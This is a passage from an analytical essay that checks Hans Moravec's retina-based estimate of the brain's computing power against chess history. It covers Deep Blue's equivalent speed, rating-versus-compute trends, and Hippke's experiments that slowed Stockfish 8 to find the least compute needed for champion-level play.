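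Comparing synapses suggests the opposite, but nobody has counted all of them in a human retina. Kim and colleagues mapped a patch of the fovea covering about 0.027 square millimetres and containing about 368,000 synapses. At that density, the whole retina would have 15 billion, which is surely too many because the fovea is unusually crowded. The patch also contains 599 ganglion cells, or about 600 synapses for each. Multiplying by the retina's 1.2 million ganglion cells gives 0.7 billion synapses. This is close to Sarpeshkar's one billion but probably too low, since ganglion cells farther from the fovea collect signals from many more cells. Carlsmith put the brain at 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, so it could have anywhere from 7,000 to 1.4 million times as many as the retina.

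Carlsmith also compared energy use, and the brain uses about 4,000 times as much as the retina. The table multiplies Moravec's 1,000 MIPS by each ratio.

| Basis | Retina | Brain | Ratio | Whole-brain figure (instructions per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, Moravec's ratio | 0.015 cm³ (implied) | 1,500 cm³ | 100,000 | 10^14 |
| Volume, measured | 0.09–0.35 cm³ | 1,500 cm³ | 4,000–17,000 | 4 × 10^12 to 2 × 10^13 |
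| All neurons | 110–140 million | 86 billion | 600–800 | 6 × 10^11 to 8 × 10^11 |
| Neurons without light-sensitive cells | At least 10 million | 86 billion | Up to 9,000 | Up to 9 × 10^12 |
| Synapses | 0.7–15 billion | 10^14 to 10^15 | 7,000–1.4 million | 7 × 10^12 to 10^15 |
| Energy use | – | – | 4,000 | 4 × 10^12 |

The synapse ratio probably overstates the difference in computing. Most retinal neurons send continuously varying signals rather than pulses, so their synapses are active nearly all the time. Carlsmith estimates that a typical synapse in the brain receives a pulse only about once a second or less often, so it should need less computation than a synapse in the retina.

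### Sandberg's objection

These ratios are useful only if the rest of the brain computes roughly as the retina does. Sandberg doubted this in the 1998 peer commentary, calling the retina "a highly optimized and fairly stereotypal neural structure". The retina also has to be flat to work, which lengthens the distances between its cells, whereas the cortex seems to be a dense three-dimensional network that could have much more computing power.

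Moravec agreed that the retina is not typical of the brain and said he would use another structure if he had convincing computer equivalents for it. He thought his estimate for the whole brain could be too high or too low. Vision is so important, and the retina has to be so thin and transparent, that evolution may have packed more computing into it than into ordinary brain tissue, which would make the estimate too high. But the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent, so evolution may have found better designs there, which would make the estimate too low.

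More recent opinion is equally unsettled. Asked whether modeling a neuron in the cortex takes about as much computation as modeling one in the retina, Baccus answered "maybe". Cortical neurons can have tens of thousands of inputs, and the cortex has far more feedback between regions. Still, he thought a comparison by volume might work. Meister didn't think the retina was particularly simple compared with other neural circuits, and he was sympathetic to scaling up from it, but as an upper limit. He expected the brain's methods to be wasteful because it uses many noisy neurons to represent a single quantity.

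Sandberg also made a mistake about neuron counts. Multiplying his ratios of 1,000 to 10,000 by 1,000 MIPS gives 1 million to 10 million MIPS, which is lower than Moravec's figure, not higher as Sandberg said. He probably just reversed the direction of the comparison, since he had introduced his ratio by saying that the brain is "just" that much larger. Using 86 billion neurons for the brain gives slightly under 1 million MIPS. His remarks about the density of the cortex do suggest a higher figure than Moravec's.

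### A range for the whole-brain figure

The ratio of measured volumes is the most defensible of these ratios. It avoids the distortion that the cerebellum causes in neuron counts, and volume measurements are much more reliable than those for synapses. By volume, the brain is about 10,000 times as large as the retina.

Multiplying Moravec's 1,000 MIPS by 10,000 gives 10^13 FLOP/s. Sarpeshkar's budget of 10^10 FLOP/s for the retina gives 10^14, which is Moravec's 1998 figure. The larger synapse budget gives about 10^15. A reasonable range for the later comparisons is therefore 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s. Moravec's figure is in the middle of this range, but partly by luck, since he assumed too little computing in the retina and too little tissue. Any task budget defined as a share of the brain has the same uncertainty, so the 1% assumed for speech becomes 10^11 to 10^13 FLOP/s.

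This range leaves out the neural networks that predict retinal firing. Scaling their compute by the measured volume ratio would give an estimate of 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP/s for the brain. If no program much smaller than these networks can do the retina's job, even the top of the range is at least a hundred times too low.

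## Did Deep Blue beat Kasparov at the compute Moravec expected?

Moravec rated Deep Blue at about 3 million MIPS, which is probably right to within a factor of three. It is much harder to show that he expected beating Kasparov to take that much compute, because the only chess figure in print before the match was the 10,000 MIPS that Zadrozny reported for grandmaster play. Deep Blue used about 300 times as much, though it also played at a higher level.

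### How Deep Blue searched

A chess program looks ahead through possible moves and replies, scores the positions it reaches, and works backwards to find the best move. One move by one player is called a ply. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues explained in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (1990) that each extra ply multiplies the number of positions by about 38, the number of moves available in a typical position. Alpha-beta pruning reduces this to about six, because once the program has found one reply that refutes a move, it can ignore the other replies to that move.

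Deep Blue divided this work between ordinary processors and special chips. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) describes a typical 12-ply search. One of the machine's 30 processors searched the first four plies in software, which increased the number of positions about a thousandfold. All 30 processors then searched the next four plies, which increased it about a thousandfold again. The 480 chess chips searched the last four plies, then followed captures and some checks until the position was quiet enough to score. The chips therefore handled more than 99% of the positions.

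Deep Blue's chess chips have no natural MIPS rating because they don't work through a list of instructions. Each chip contains an eight-by-eight array of circuits, one for each square of the board. To find a capture, the circuits for squares holding the moving side's pieces send out attack signals, which cross empty squares until they reach a piece. The array selects the most valuable piece under attack and then the least valuable piece that can take it. Other circuits score the position for features such as king safety and pawn structure. Each position takes about ten clock cycles, so one chip can examine 2 to 2.5 million positions per second.

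Moravec rated the chips by the ordinary computer that could replace them, which greatly raises the estimate of Deep Blue's speed. He put its general-purpose power at only 1,000 MIPS. Zadrozny gave a single 1995 IBM workstation 1,000 MIPS, so 30 such processors might have had 30,000 MIPS. Even that is only 1% of the speed Moravec assigned to Deep Blue when it played chess.

### Checking the 3 million MIPS

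Moravec multiplied 200 million positions per second by 16,000 instructions per position, his average for chess programs on ordinary computers. The product is 3.2 × 10^12 instructions per second, or 3.2 million MIPS, which he rounded to 3 million.

The search speed is well supported, since Hsu also gave 200 million positions per second as the sustained speed. The theoretical peak was about a billion, with all 480 chips running at full speed. Hsu thought more work on the software could have made the machine two to four times faster, but the team spent the time on Deep Blue's chess knowledge instead. Moravec wrongly gave the number of chips as 256, but this doesn't matter here because he used the speed of the whole machine.

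One lower estimate comes from Robert Hyatt, who wrote the chess programs Cray Blitz and Crafty. In *Nodes per second*, a 2011 thread on the TalkChess forum, he put the 1997 machine's average at about 100 million positions per second. An article quoted in the same thread gives that speed for the 1996 version of Deep Blue, so Hyatt may have had the earlier machine in mind. Hsu is the better source because he designed the chips.

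The number of instructions per position is less certain. Hsu estimated that a general-purpose computer would need up to 40,000 instructions to do what a chip did for one position. He treated 40,000 as the average, which gave 8 million MIPS sustained and 40 million at peak. If 40,000 is the maximum, both results are too high. The chips needed their most elaborate scoring for only about 15% of positions in a search of realistic depth.

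Other programs used fewer instructions per position. According to the TalkChess thread, Hyatt's program Blitz examined 100 positions per second in 1976 on a 1.3-MIPS computer, or 13,000 instructions per position. Chess 4.8, from Northwestern University, examined almost 4,000 per second at 18 MIPS, or about 4,500 instructions each. Programs of the 1990s used even fewer. Fritz examined 170,000 positions per second on a 150-megahertz Pentium, or fewer than 900 clock cycles each. A Pentium can execute more than one instruction per cycle, but not nearly enough for Fritz to have used 16,000 instructions per position.

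Using Fritz's count would reduce the estimate for Deep Blue to less than 400,000 MIPS, but this assumes that the two programs did equal work on each position, which they probably didn't. Hsu believed that his chip's scoring function was more complicated than any in the computer-chess literature. He also reported that a single chip, slowed by a hardware bug to about the speed of the fastest PC program, won all ten games against two leading commercial programs. However, *Murray Campbell lecture at University of Washington* (brucemo, 1997), a set of notes on a talk by another member of the team, gives a speed of 2 million positions per second for what seems to be the same match. At that speed, the chip would also have had a large advantage in search, so its wins would be weaker evidence that it did more work on each position. Hsu also warned that the chip won by exploiting particular weaknesses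 in the PC programs.

| Positions per second | Instructions per position | Equivalent MIPS | Share of the 1998 whole-brain figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 million | 4,500 (Chess 4.8) | 900,000 | 1/110 |
| 100 million | 16,000 (Moravec's average) | 1.6 million | 1/60 |
| 200 million | 13,000 (Blitz) | 2.6 million | 1/40 |
| 200 million | 16,000 (Moravec's average) | 3.2 million | 1/30 |
| 200 million | 40,000 (Hsu's maximum) | 8 million | 1/12 |
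| 1 billion (peak) | 40,000 (Hsu's maximum) | 40 million | 2/5 |

Excluding the peak speed, which the machine didn't sustain, the figures range from roughly 1 million to 8 million MIPS, with Moravec's near the middle.

### Grandmaster and champion

Deep Blue's first-success compute is well below the 1998 whole-brain figure anywhere in this range. It is also below the 1988 figure of 10 million MIPS, though at 8 million only just, so both figures hold as upper limits. (What a share of 1/30 means is a separate question.)

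The right test of the more specific figure, 10,000 MIPS for grandmaster chess, is a weaker machine than Deep Blue. Deep Thought, which Hsu and three other graduate students built at Carnegie Mellon, beat the grandmaster Bent Larsen in 1988 and tied for first place in the same tournament. By the summer of 1990, it had scored 50% in ten tournament games against grandmasters. Its US Chess Federation rating was 2552, in the lower half of the grandmaster range.

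Deep Thought examined 750,000 positions per second. At 16,000 instructions per position, that is 12,000 MIPS, almost exactly the figure Zadrozny reported. Using 4,500 or 40,000 instructions per position gives 3,400 or 30,000 MIPS, both within a factor of ten of that figure.

This is a hit by the standard set earlier, but the close match also makes it more likely that Moravec got his figure by rating Deep Thought. Carnegie Mellon's other strong chess machine, Hitech, examined 120,000 positions per second, which comes to only about 1,900 MIPS.

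Moving from grandmaster to champion level took far more computing power. Deep Blue searched about 270 times as fast as Deep Thought. Comparing Deep Blue with the grandmaster figure therefore requires a way to convert rating points into computing power.

### Moravec's chess chart

In *Agony to ecstasy*, a chart from *Robot*, Moravec (1998) traced the rating of chess machines from 800 in 1956 to over 2700 in 1997. Over the same period, the number of move sequences they could explore rose ten-millionfold. The rating therefore rose about 270 points for each tenfold increase in search (1,900 points over seven powers of ten), or about 80 points per doubling (270 times 0.3, the base-10 logarithm of 2).

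Moravec's starting rating of 800 is doubtful. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) reports that its researchers could not find his sources for these ratings. They used the 800 anyway, because the main alternative was another unsourced chart, which put a machine above 1000 in about 1950. Nobody could have rated the earliest programs from tournament play. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) says that the first program able to play a full game appeared in 1957, and that the first to enter a tournament did so about ten years later. If the true starting rating was 1000, the slope falls to about 240 points.

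Better-documented data give a similar slope. Thompson and colleagues collected 31 programs from 1957 to 2019 and found an average gain of 242 points for each tenfold increase in computing power, measured in chess positions. Hsu and colleagues reported in 1990 that each extra ply added about 200 points. Since each ply requires six times as many positions, that is about 260 points per tenfold increase. The Deep Blue team assumed 200 when they planned the hardware to beat Kasparov.

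None of these slopes isolates the effect of faster search. In his caption, Moravec also credits a handful of good ideas, stored openings and endings, and better scoring of positions. Thompson and colleagues found that computing power accounted for 88% of the variation in ratings, but programs and hardware improved together over those decades, so that figure includes the effect of any software improvements that kept pace with the hardware. Thompson and colleagues based their claim that more computing power causes better play on developers' own experiments, not on the regression.

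### Did the trend predict 1997?

The chart appeared after the match, so it can't count as a forecast. But the researchers who had published the 1990 slope seven years earlier used it to make one. They planned a machine that would examine more than a billion positions per second, about a thousand times as many as Deep Thought. If the trend held, the machine would play at a level of 3400, about 800 points above Deep Thought, and they thought it might beat Kasparov as early as 1992. Kasparov granted that such a machine might defeat most grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!"

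He was wrong about the outcome, but winning was also harder than the team had expected. Their machine won only narrowly, five years later than they had hoped and at a fifth of the planned speed.

| Machine | Year of rating | Positions per second | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess 4.8 | 1979 | Almost 4,000 | Just over 2000 |
| Belle | 1983 | About 160,000 | 2200 |
| Deep Thought | 1990 | 750,000 | 2552 |
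| Deep Blue | 1997 | 200 million | About 2875, from six games |

Between Chess 4.8 and Deep Thought, the rating rose by about 240 points for each tenfold increase in speed, which matches the trend, but the gains were uneven. Belle, a special-purpose machine from Bell Laboratories, was 40 times as fast as Chess 4.8 but only about 200 points stronger. Deep Thought was another 350 points stronger with less than five times Belle's speed. It used a new method to search deeper wherever one side had only a single good reply, which may explain part of the jump.

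From Deep Thought to Deep Blue, the rating gain fell to about 130 points per tenfold increase. This figure is rough because the two ratings come from different scales and very different numbers of games. Even so, if the earlier trend had continued, Deep Blue would have been rated between about 3000 and 3200. At that strength, it should have scored nearly five points out of six, or more, against Kasparov, who was rated about 2815, but it scored three and a half.

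The same trend can be used to predict how much computing power a machine would have needed to match Kasparov. Deep Thought was about 260 points short of him. At 200 to 270 points per tenfold increase in speed, a machine would have needed to be 9 to 21 times faster to close the gap. That is 7 to 15 million positions per second, or about 110,000 to 250,000 MIPS. Deep Blue's 3 million MIPS is 13 to 28 times higher, so by the standard used here the prediction was a near miss, and it was too low. Starting from Moravec's 10,000 MIPS instead of Deep Thought's 12,000 changes the result very little.

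Kasparov gave a reason to expect such a shortfall in a 1990 argument that the very best players could prepare for a machine and exploit its special weaknesses. In 1989 he had easily beaten an experimental Deep Thought that searched more than 2 million positions per second. In 1996 he lost his first game against Deep Blue, then found its weaknesses, drew two games and won three. Hsu wrote of Deep Blue's defeat that "computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice".

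The team responded by putting more chess knowledge on the chip and making it adjustable, so that they could change the importance of each feature between games, as they did during the 1997 match. If the article in the TalkChess thread is right about the 1996 machine, Deep Blue's speed also doubled, which on the trend is worth only 60 to 80 rating points. Its score against Kasparov rose from two points out of six in 1996 to three and a half in 1997, equivalent to a gain of almost 180 rating points. Two short matches can't measure the gain accurately, but knowledge probably contributed at least as much as speed.

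### Does one match show parity?

Kasparov won the first game of the 1997 match and lost the second, and the next three were draws. On 11 May he resigned early in the sixth game, and Deep Blue won the match 3.5 to 2.5.

Hsu calculated a rating of 2875 for Deep Blue from this score and Kasparov's own rating, but said that six games were too few to take it very seriously. If the two players were exactly equal and drew half their games, Deep Blue would score 3.5 or more in 39% of such matches. With a similar model, a machine 100 points weaker than Kasparov would do so in about one match in ten, and one 200 points weaker in about one in a hundred. The match is therefore good evidence that Deep Blue was not far weaker than Kasparov, but it can't show that Deep Blue was better.

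Kasparov may also have played below his usual strength. The Washington Examiner described a psychological collapse after the second game and quoted him as saying, "I lost my fighting spirit." In *The Implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (1997), Seirawan, Simon and Munakata assessed the result separately. Yasser Seirawan, a leading American grandmaster who had commentated on the match, began the title of his assessment with "Still No Match".

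In *Historic trends in chess AI*, AI Impacts dates superhuman chess to the 1997 match. Its 2020 page instead gives 2006, when a program's rating first passed the highest human rating. AI Impacts also notes there that winning one match doesn't mean Deep Blue had a higher rating than Kasparov. The standard used here requires only a match win against the reigning champion, so Deep Blue qualifies in 1997.

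Deep Blue Jr., a smaller version that ran on a single workstation, scored better than three to one against the grandmasters working on the project, whose ratings averaged in the high 2500s. Hsu concluded that it played at above 2700, among the ten best players in the world. One workstation could control at most 16 chips, which together could search up to 40 million positions per second. At 16,000 instructions per position, that is at most 640,000 MIPS. The games suggest that a machine could come close to the champion's level with a fifth of Deep Blue's computing power or less, though they were not public tournament games and Hsu didn't say how many there were.

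The 3 million MIPS figure is for slow chess. A fast game would have given a much lower one, because people lose more of their strength than computers do when they have to hurry. Regulation games gave the players an average of at least three minutes per move, enough for Deep Blue to examine nearly 40 billion positions. A computer first beat a grandmaster in 1977, in a game with five minutes for each player, when the leading program examined only a few thousand positions per second. No computer beat a grandmaster at regulation speed until 1988.

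An error in Deep Blue's rating would affect the compute score only moderately. If the machine was really 100 points weaker than Kasparov, the long-run trend implies that parity would have required two to three times its computing power. On the flatter slope between Deep Thought and Deep Blue, parity would have required about six times as much, or roughly 18 million MIPS. That is less than a fifth of the 1998 whole-brain figure but almost twice the 1988 figure.

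## How little compute does champion-level chess need with later programs?

In 1999 Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chip, wrote that a redesigned version could search about 30 million positions per second, and that a desktop or even a laptop with one inside might beat the world champion. Champion-level chess ended up needing far less hardware than that because the programs improved. Stockfish 8, a free program from 2016, seems to reach Kasparov's rating after searching about 80,000 positions per move, compared with nearly 40 billion for Deep Blue.

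### Hippke's experiment

The main evidence comes from Hippke's *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020). A hardware overhang exists when computers are already fast enough for a task but the programs are not yet good enough. Hippke ran about 10,000 matches among Stockfish 8, slowed versions of it and a series of older chess engines, which he used for calibration. He slowed Stockfish by limiting the number of positions it could search, then used old benchmark results to convert each limit into MIPS.

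With its computing speed cut to 68 MIPS, Stockfish matched Kasparov's rating of 2850. That is about the speed of a 100-megahertz 486, a desktop processor from 1994. Moravec rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS, about 44,000 times as much.

Hippke's own follow-up shows that he was too optimistic in putting the error in his compute estimates at less than 50%. In *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021), he started from a published rating of 3302 for Stockfish 8 on a 2.4-gigahertz Athlon processor. The rating comes from the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL), which rate engines by their games against each other. At 40 moves in 15 minutes, the program had 22.5 seconds per move, enough to search 17.5 million positions. Hippke then played Stockfish against a copy with half the thinking time, measured the loss in rating, and repeated the halving until the program searched only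 4,300 positions per move.

The rating was 2977 at 136,500 positions per move and 2802 at 68,300, so matching Kasparov's 2850 would take about 83,000. The number 68 appears in both posts, as MIPS in the first and as thousands of positions in the second. The MIPS scale in the first post may have been little more than a relabelled count of positions, so it needs a separate check.

Hippke's benchmarks allow an estimate of how many instructions Stockfish 8 executes per position. A 33-megahertz 386 from 1989 searches about 1,000 positions per second with it and executes roughly 10 million instructions per second, or 10,000 per position. A 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995 searches 6,200 positions per second, or one every 12,000 clock cycles. It can execute at most two instructions per cycle, so it uses at most about 24,000 per position. Moravec's average for chess programs, 16,000 instructions per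 position, lies between these two figures.

Searching 83,000 positions at 16,000 instructions each takes 1.3 billion instructions. Doing that in 22.5 seconds requires 59 MIPS, close to Hippke's 68. But Kasparov and Deep Blue had about three minutes per move, and at that pace Stockfish needs only 7 MIPS. By this reckoning even the 386 was fast enough, since it could search 180,000 positions in three minutes, which corresponds to a rating of about 3000 on Hippke's curve.

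### Engine ratings and human ratings

The weakest step is treating a 2850 rating on the CCRL engine list as equal to Kasparov's 2850. Elo ratings only compare players within a group whose members play each other, and the engines on that list don't play people.

A program's rating against people can differ greatly from its rating against other programs. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) entered one neural network on the chess site Lichess, where it earned a fast-chess rating of 2895 against people but only 2299 against other programs. A gap in that direction would make Hippke's estimate too cautious, but Lichess and CCRL use different rating scales, so the gap may not carry over.

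If CCRL ratings are instead 200 points too high by human standards, Stockfish 8 would need about 340,000 positions per move, four times as many. If they are 400 points too high, it would need about 2.8 million.

Self-play introduces an error in the other direction. Hippke noted in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) that Stockfish 13 was 631 points ahead of version 3 in the Stockfish team's own tests, but 379 points ahead on the CCRL list, which includes many different engines. The 2021 curve also comes from Stockfish playing itself, so it may exaggerate how much strength the program loses when it searches less. Shrinking the losses by the same ratio would reduce the search needed to match Kasparov to about 23,000 positions per move. This is only a rough guide, because self-play may not exaggerate differences in version and differences in speed by the same ratio.

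The curve is also noisy. Near Kasparov's level, one halving of compute lowered the rating by 53 points and the next by 175, though the true curve is presumably smooth. An error of 60 points would change the required compute by about half.

### Memory and tuning

Hippke gave Stockfish a gigabyte of memory, far more than any desktop computer had in 1994. The extra memory probably matters little, because chess programs use most of their memory to store positions they have already scored, and 83,000 positions at about ten bytes each take up less than a megabyte. Hippke also reported that changing the memory size shifts Stockfish's rating by only a few points.

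A more important limitation is that programmers developed Stockfish on later hardware. They test each change over thousands of fast games, which nobody could have done on a 486. The experiment therefore shows what a 1994 computer could have run, but it is little evidence of what anyone could have written for it at the time.

This history suggests, though, that the estimate is too high for the minimum running compute. Stockfish's developers tune it for searches of millions of positions per move, and Hippke thought nobody optimizes it for much smaller searches. He also expected adapting the code to old processors to make it a few times faster. A program written to search 80,000 positions per move could probably reach the same level of play with fewer.

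### How much progress is adaptation?

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021), the AI researcher Paul Christiano offered up to $10,000 for an experiment to separate improvements that help at any speed from those that only help on fast machines. The first part would measure how many times less compute a new engine needs to beat an old one running on hardware from the old engine's time. The second would measure how many times more compute an old engine needs to beat a new one running on modern hardware. If programmers have mostly adapted their engines to bigger computers, the second ratio should be much larger than the first.

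Hippke tried the second half with Rebel 6, from a family of programs that had been among the strongest of the 1980s and 1990s. It lost all 1,000 games to a current Stockfish, which was too one-sided to give a compute ratio, so he compared two versions of Stockfish. Version 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to match version 13, from 2021. Good desktop processors became only eight times faster over the same period, so at this level software improvements contributed more than hardware improvements. The games lasted 30 seconds or less, and Hippke only assumed that longer games would give the same result.

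Later graphs by Hippke suggest that Stockfish 8 could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the compute used by the winner, Fritz. That 50-fold gain over 21 years is about 20% a year, compared with about 54% a year for a 32-fold gain over eight years. The programs and periods differ, but adaptation would produce this kind of contrast. Only the slower kind of progress lowers the compute needed to reach a fixed level such as Kasparov's.

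### The slope of the curve

Adaptation also helps to explain why Hippke's curve has a different shape from Moravec's chart of chess machines.

| Data | Positions per move | Rating | Points per doubling | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 8, low range | 4,300 to 68,300 | 1903 to 2802 | 225 | 750 |
| Stockfish 8, middle range | 68,300 to 1.1 million | 2802 to 3205 | 101 | 335 |
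| Stockfish 8, high range | 1.1 million to 17.5 million | 3205 to 3302 | 24 | 80 |
| Stockfish 8, whole range | 4,300 to 17.5 million | 1903 to 3302 | 117 | 390 |
| Moravec's chart, 1956 to 1997 | A ten-millionfold increase | 800 to over 2700 | About 80 | About 270 |

Moravec's average is of the same order as Stockfish's slope near Kasparov's level, but a single program doesn't improve at a steady rate as compute increases. Extra search helps enormously when a program searches very little, and hardly at all once its search covers nearly everything that matters. Moravec's chart combines many programs, each written for the computers of its day, so newer programs replaced older ones before the gains from speed ran out.

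Other engines also gain less from each doubling as they search more positions, though the gains shrink at different search sizes. Hippke cited a test of Houdini 3, a 2013 engine, in which the gain per doubling fell below 70 points only above 4 million positions per move, compared with about 1 million for Stockfish 8. *The New Chess World Champion*, a commentary on computer chess from the time of the Komodo 8 engine, reports that the accepted gain per doubling had fallen from 50 points to about 30 in ten years.

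This curvature makes it risky to extend Moravec's slope downwards. If Stockfish started at a rating of 3302 and lost 270 points for each tenfold cut in positions per move, it would reach 2850 at about 370,000 positions, more than four times the number on Hippke's curve.

### Neural networks inside the search

Stockfish 8 scored positions with rules that people had written and tuned. In August 2020 the Stockfish team added an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE. The network's inputs describe which pieces stand where, and a move changes only a few of them. The program can adjust the first layer's stored totals instead of recalculating them, which makes the network fast enough to use throughout a search. By version 16.1 the team had removed the hand-written scoring.

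Engines have kept improving since. The Stockfish team estimated that version 17 analyses games at least six times as fast as version 14 at roughly the same quality. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists April 2026 CCRL ratings of 3652 for Stockfish and 3444 for Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned by playing itself and combines search with a much larger network than Stockfish's. Stockfish 19 has since scored up to 44 points higher than version 18 in the Stockfish team's own tests.

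These gains come from modern hardware and don't show how much compute the latest version would need for a rating of 2850. A network needs many multiplications per position, and a 486 could not do several at a time as a modern processor does. In 2020 Hippke found that Leela needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on an old Pentium. The announcement of Stockfish 18 says the program is stronger than any human even on older or low-end hardware, but it gives no minimum speed.

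### Networks that don't search

Some networks play well without looking ahead. Ruoss and colleagues trained a network with 270 million adjustable weights to predict how Stockfish 16 would score each legal move, and it plays the move with the highest predicted score. Its rating of 2895 against people is grandmaster level, but only in fast chess, which favours computers.

In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, Monroe and Chalmers (2024) matched that strength with a thirtieth of the compute. Their network has 243 million weights and picks a move in a single pass, which they count as 12.8 billion operations. They seem to count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, so the total is about 26 billion FLOPs per move. If we assume five seconds per move in fast chess, that is 5 × 10^9 FLOP/s, or about 5,000 MIPS.

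Leela's BT4 network has the same number of layers and the same width. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes it as grandmaster-level without search, but the paper's only reported test against a human is a 5–0 win over a player rated above 2100. Many players weaker than a grandmaster would probably also win such a match easily.

None of these networks has shown champion-level play at regulation speed, and they use more compute to play than the search programs seem to need. Training them took far more. Monroe and Chalmers trained their network on about 15 billion positions, which takes around 10^21 FLOPs if learning from a position takes three times as much compute as evaluating it. Generating the training games took even more. An earlier network of about 100 million weights had played 500 million games, examining 600 positions for each move.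 That took roughly 6 × 10^23 FLOPs, enough to run the finished network for more than 20 trillion moves.

Ruoss and colleagues needed 8,864 days of processor time just to have Stockfish score their training positions. Stockfish's own small network also depends on such scoring, since its developers train it on more than 100 billion positions that Leela has evaluated. Stockfish 8 had no neural network, so its low running compute doesn't depend on training one, although its developers used a lot of computing power on test games.

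### Small machines against people

Games against people avoid the problem of engine ratings, but few matched a weak computer against a very strong player. In 2003 the program Deep Junior drew a six-game match with Kasparov, who was no longer champion but still had the world's highest rating. Its computer peaked at about 15,000 MIPS, 1/200 of Deep Blue's speed.

The smallest machine with a strong result is a phone with a 528-megahertz processor, which runs roughly 500 MIPS at about one instruction per cycle. HIARCS's *Mercosur Cup 2009* records that the HIARCS engine scored 9.5 out of 10 on this phone in a tournament in Buenos Aires. That score is equivalent to a rating of 2938, higher than Kasparov ever had.

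Pocket Fritz 4's result in Buenos Aires is weaker evidence than it looks, because its opponents' average rating was only 2427 and the best of them was rated 2522. With one more draw instead of a win, its performance rating would have dropped to about 2810. ChessBase's *Breakthrough performance by Pocket Fritz 4 in Buenos Aires* (2009) identifies the engine as HIARCS 13.0. A month later the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which rates programs mainly by their games against each other, gave the previous version, HIARCS 12.1, a rating of 2749 on a handheld computer. That is 100 points below Kasparov. If HIARCS gains as much from extra speed as Stockfish does in this range, doubling its speed would close the gap, so about 1,000 MIPS should be enough for champion level.

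Ratings of chess programs on desktop computers support a figure of this size. Hippke noted that by 2005 Shredder 9, running on a 1,200-megahertz Athlon, had passed human level on the Swedish rating list. At one to three instructions per cycle, that processor ran at 1,200 to 3,600 MIPS. AI Impacts records that the engine Rybka reached 2902 on the same list in 2006.

A 2014 match shows how much programs improved after that. Silver (2014), in *Komodo 8*, ran the new Komodo 8 on a phone against Deep Shredder 10, a leading engine of 2006, on a desktop computer about 50 times as fast. Komodo won four games and drew two. Six games are too few to measure the difference in strength precisely, and the match appeared on the site of a company that sells Komodo, but luck is an unlikely explanation for such a clear win on the much slower device.

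### The least known compute

The table gives the operations per move at the regulation chess pace of three minutes a move. The figures for Deep Blue and Stockfish use Moravec's 16,000 instructions per position.

| Program | Evidence of champion level | Operations per move | MIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue, 1997 | Beat Kasparov | 6 × 10^14 | 3 million |
| Deep Junior, 2003 | Drew with Kasparov | 3 × 10^12 | 15,000 |
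| Shredder 9 on a desktop, 2005 | Rating on an engine list | 2 × 10^11 to 6 × 10^11 | 1,200 to 3,600 |
| HIARCS on a phone, 2009 | Tournament win against much weaker players | 10^11 | About 500 |
| Stockfish 8 with reduced search | Engine rating, extrapolated by self-play | 1.3 × 10^9 | 7 |

The lowest known compute for champion-level chess is probably between 7 and 1,000 MIPS. The lower figure is right if engine ratings hold against human players, and the upper figure depends much less on that assumption. Hippke's 68 MIPS, or about 7 × 10^7 FLOP/s, is a sensible central estimate. At that speed, Stockfish 8 can search about 765,000 positions in three minutes per move, which gives it a rating of roughly 3150 on Hippke's curve. It would therefore still play at champion level if the engine ratings were 300 points too high.

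Even 1,000 MIPS is 1/3,000 of Deep Blue's speed and a tenth of the 10,000 MIPS that Zadrozny reported for grandmaster play. The central estimate is about 1/150 of Zadrozny's figure, even though it is for a stronger player.

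## Can a whole-brain figure set a budget for a narrow task such as chess?

Champion-level chess probably takes between 7 and 1,000 MIPS, yet Moravec credited Kasparov with using a thirtieth of his brain's power, or about 3 million MIPS. This gap counts mostly against the 1/30 rather than the whole-brain figure. The retina calculation gives no way to work out how much of the brain's computing power goes into chess, so it can set an upper limit for chess but not a budget.

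### Where the 1/30 comes from

Written as a prediction, Moravec's argument would run as follows.

1. The brain is worth 100 million MIPS.
2. Kasparov can apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30.
3. A machine that matches him therefore needs about 3 million MIPS.

Moravec calculated the share of human brainpower applied to chess by dividing Deep Blue's speed, about 3 million MIPS, by his whole-brain estimate, and then judged the result plausible. If he had estimated the share independently, the whole-brain figure would have given an excellent prediction of Deep Blue's speed. In *ROBOT*, Moravec (1998) gave the share as 3% and concluded that the match "supports our retina-based extrapolation".

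In symbols, C = s × B, where C is the compute needed to match Kasparov, B is the whole-brain figure and s is the share of B used for chess. If s can take any value up to 1, every C smaller than B fits. The match therefore supports B more strongly the more narrowly someone could have fixed s beforehand. If anyone in 1996 had had good reason to put s between 1/100 and 1/10, the match would have confirmed B to within about a factor of three either way, but nobody had such a reason.

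The table shows the share implied by three chess figures and by each of Moravec's estimates for the brain.

| Compute for chess | 1970s estimate (1 million MIPS) | 1988 estimate (10 million MIPS) | 1998 estimate (100 million MIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million MIPS (Deep Blue) | 3 times the brain | 1/3 | 1/30 |
| 10,000 MIPS (grandmaster play, from Zadrozny) | 1/100 | 1/1,000 | 1/10,000 |
| 68 MIPS (Stockfish 8, from Hippke) | 1/15,000 | 1/150,000 | 1/1.5 million |

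The first share is impossible, but Moravec could have called any of the others plausible, even the one of less than a millionth. The impossible share does not refute the 1970s estimate, because Deep Blue used far more computing power than champion-level chess requires.

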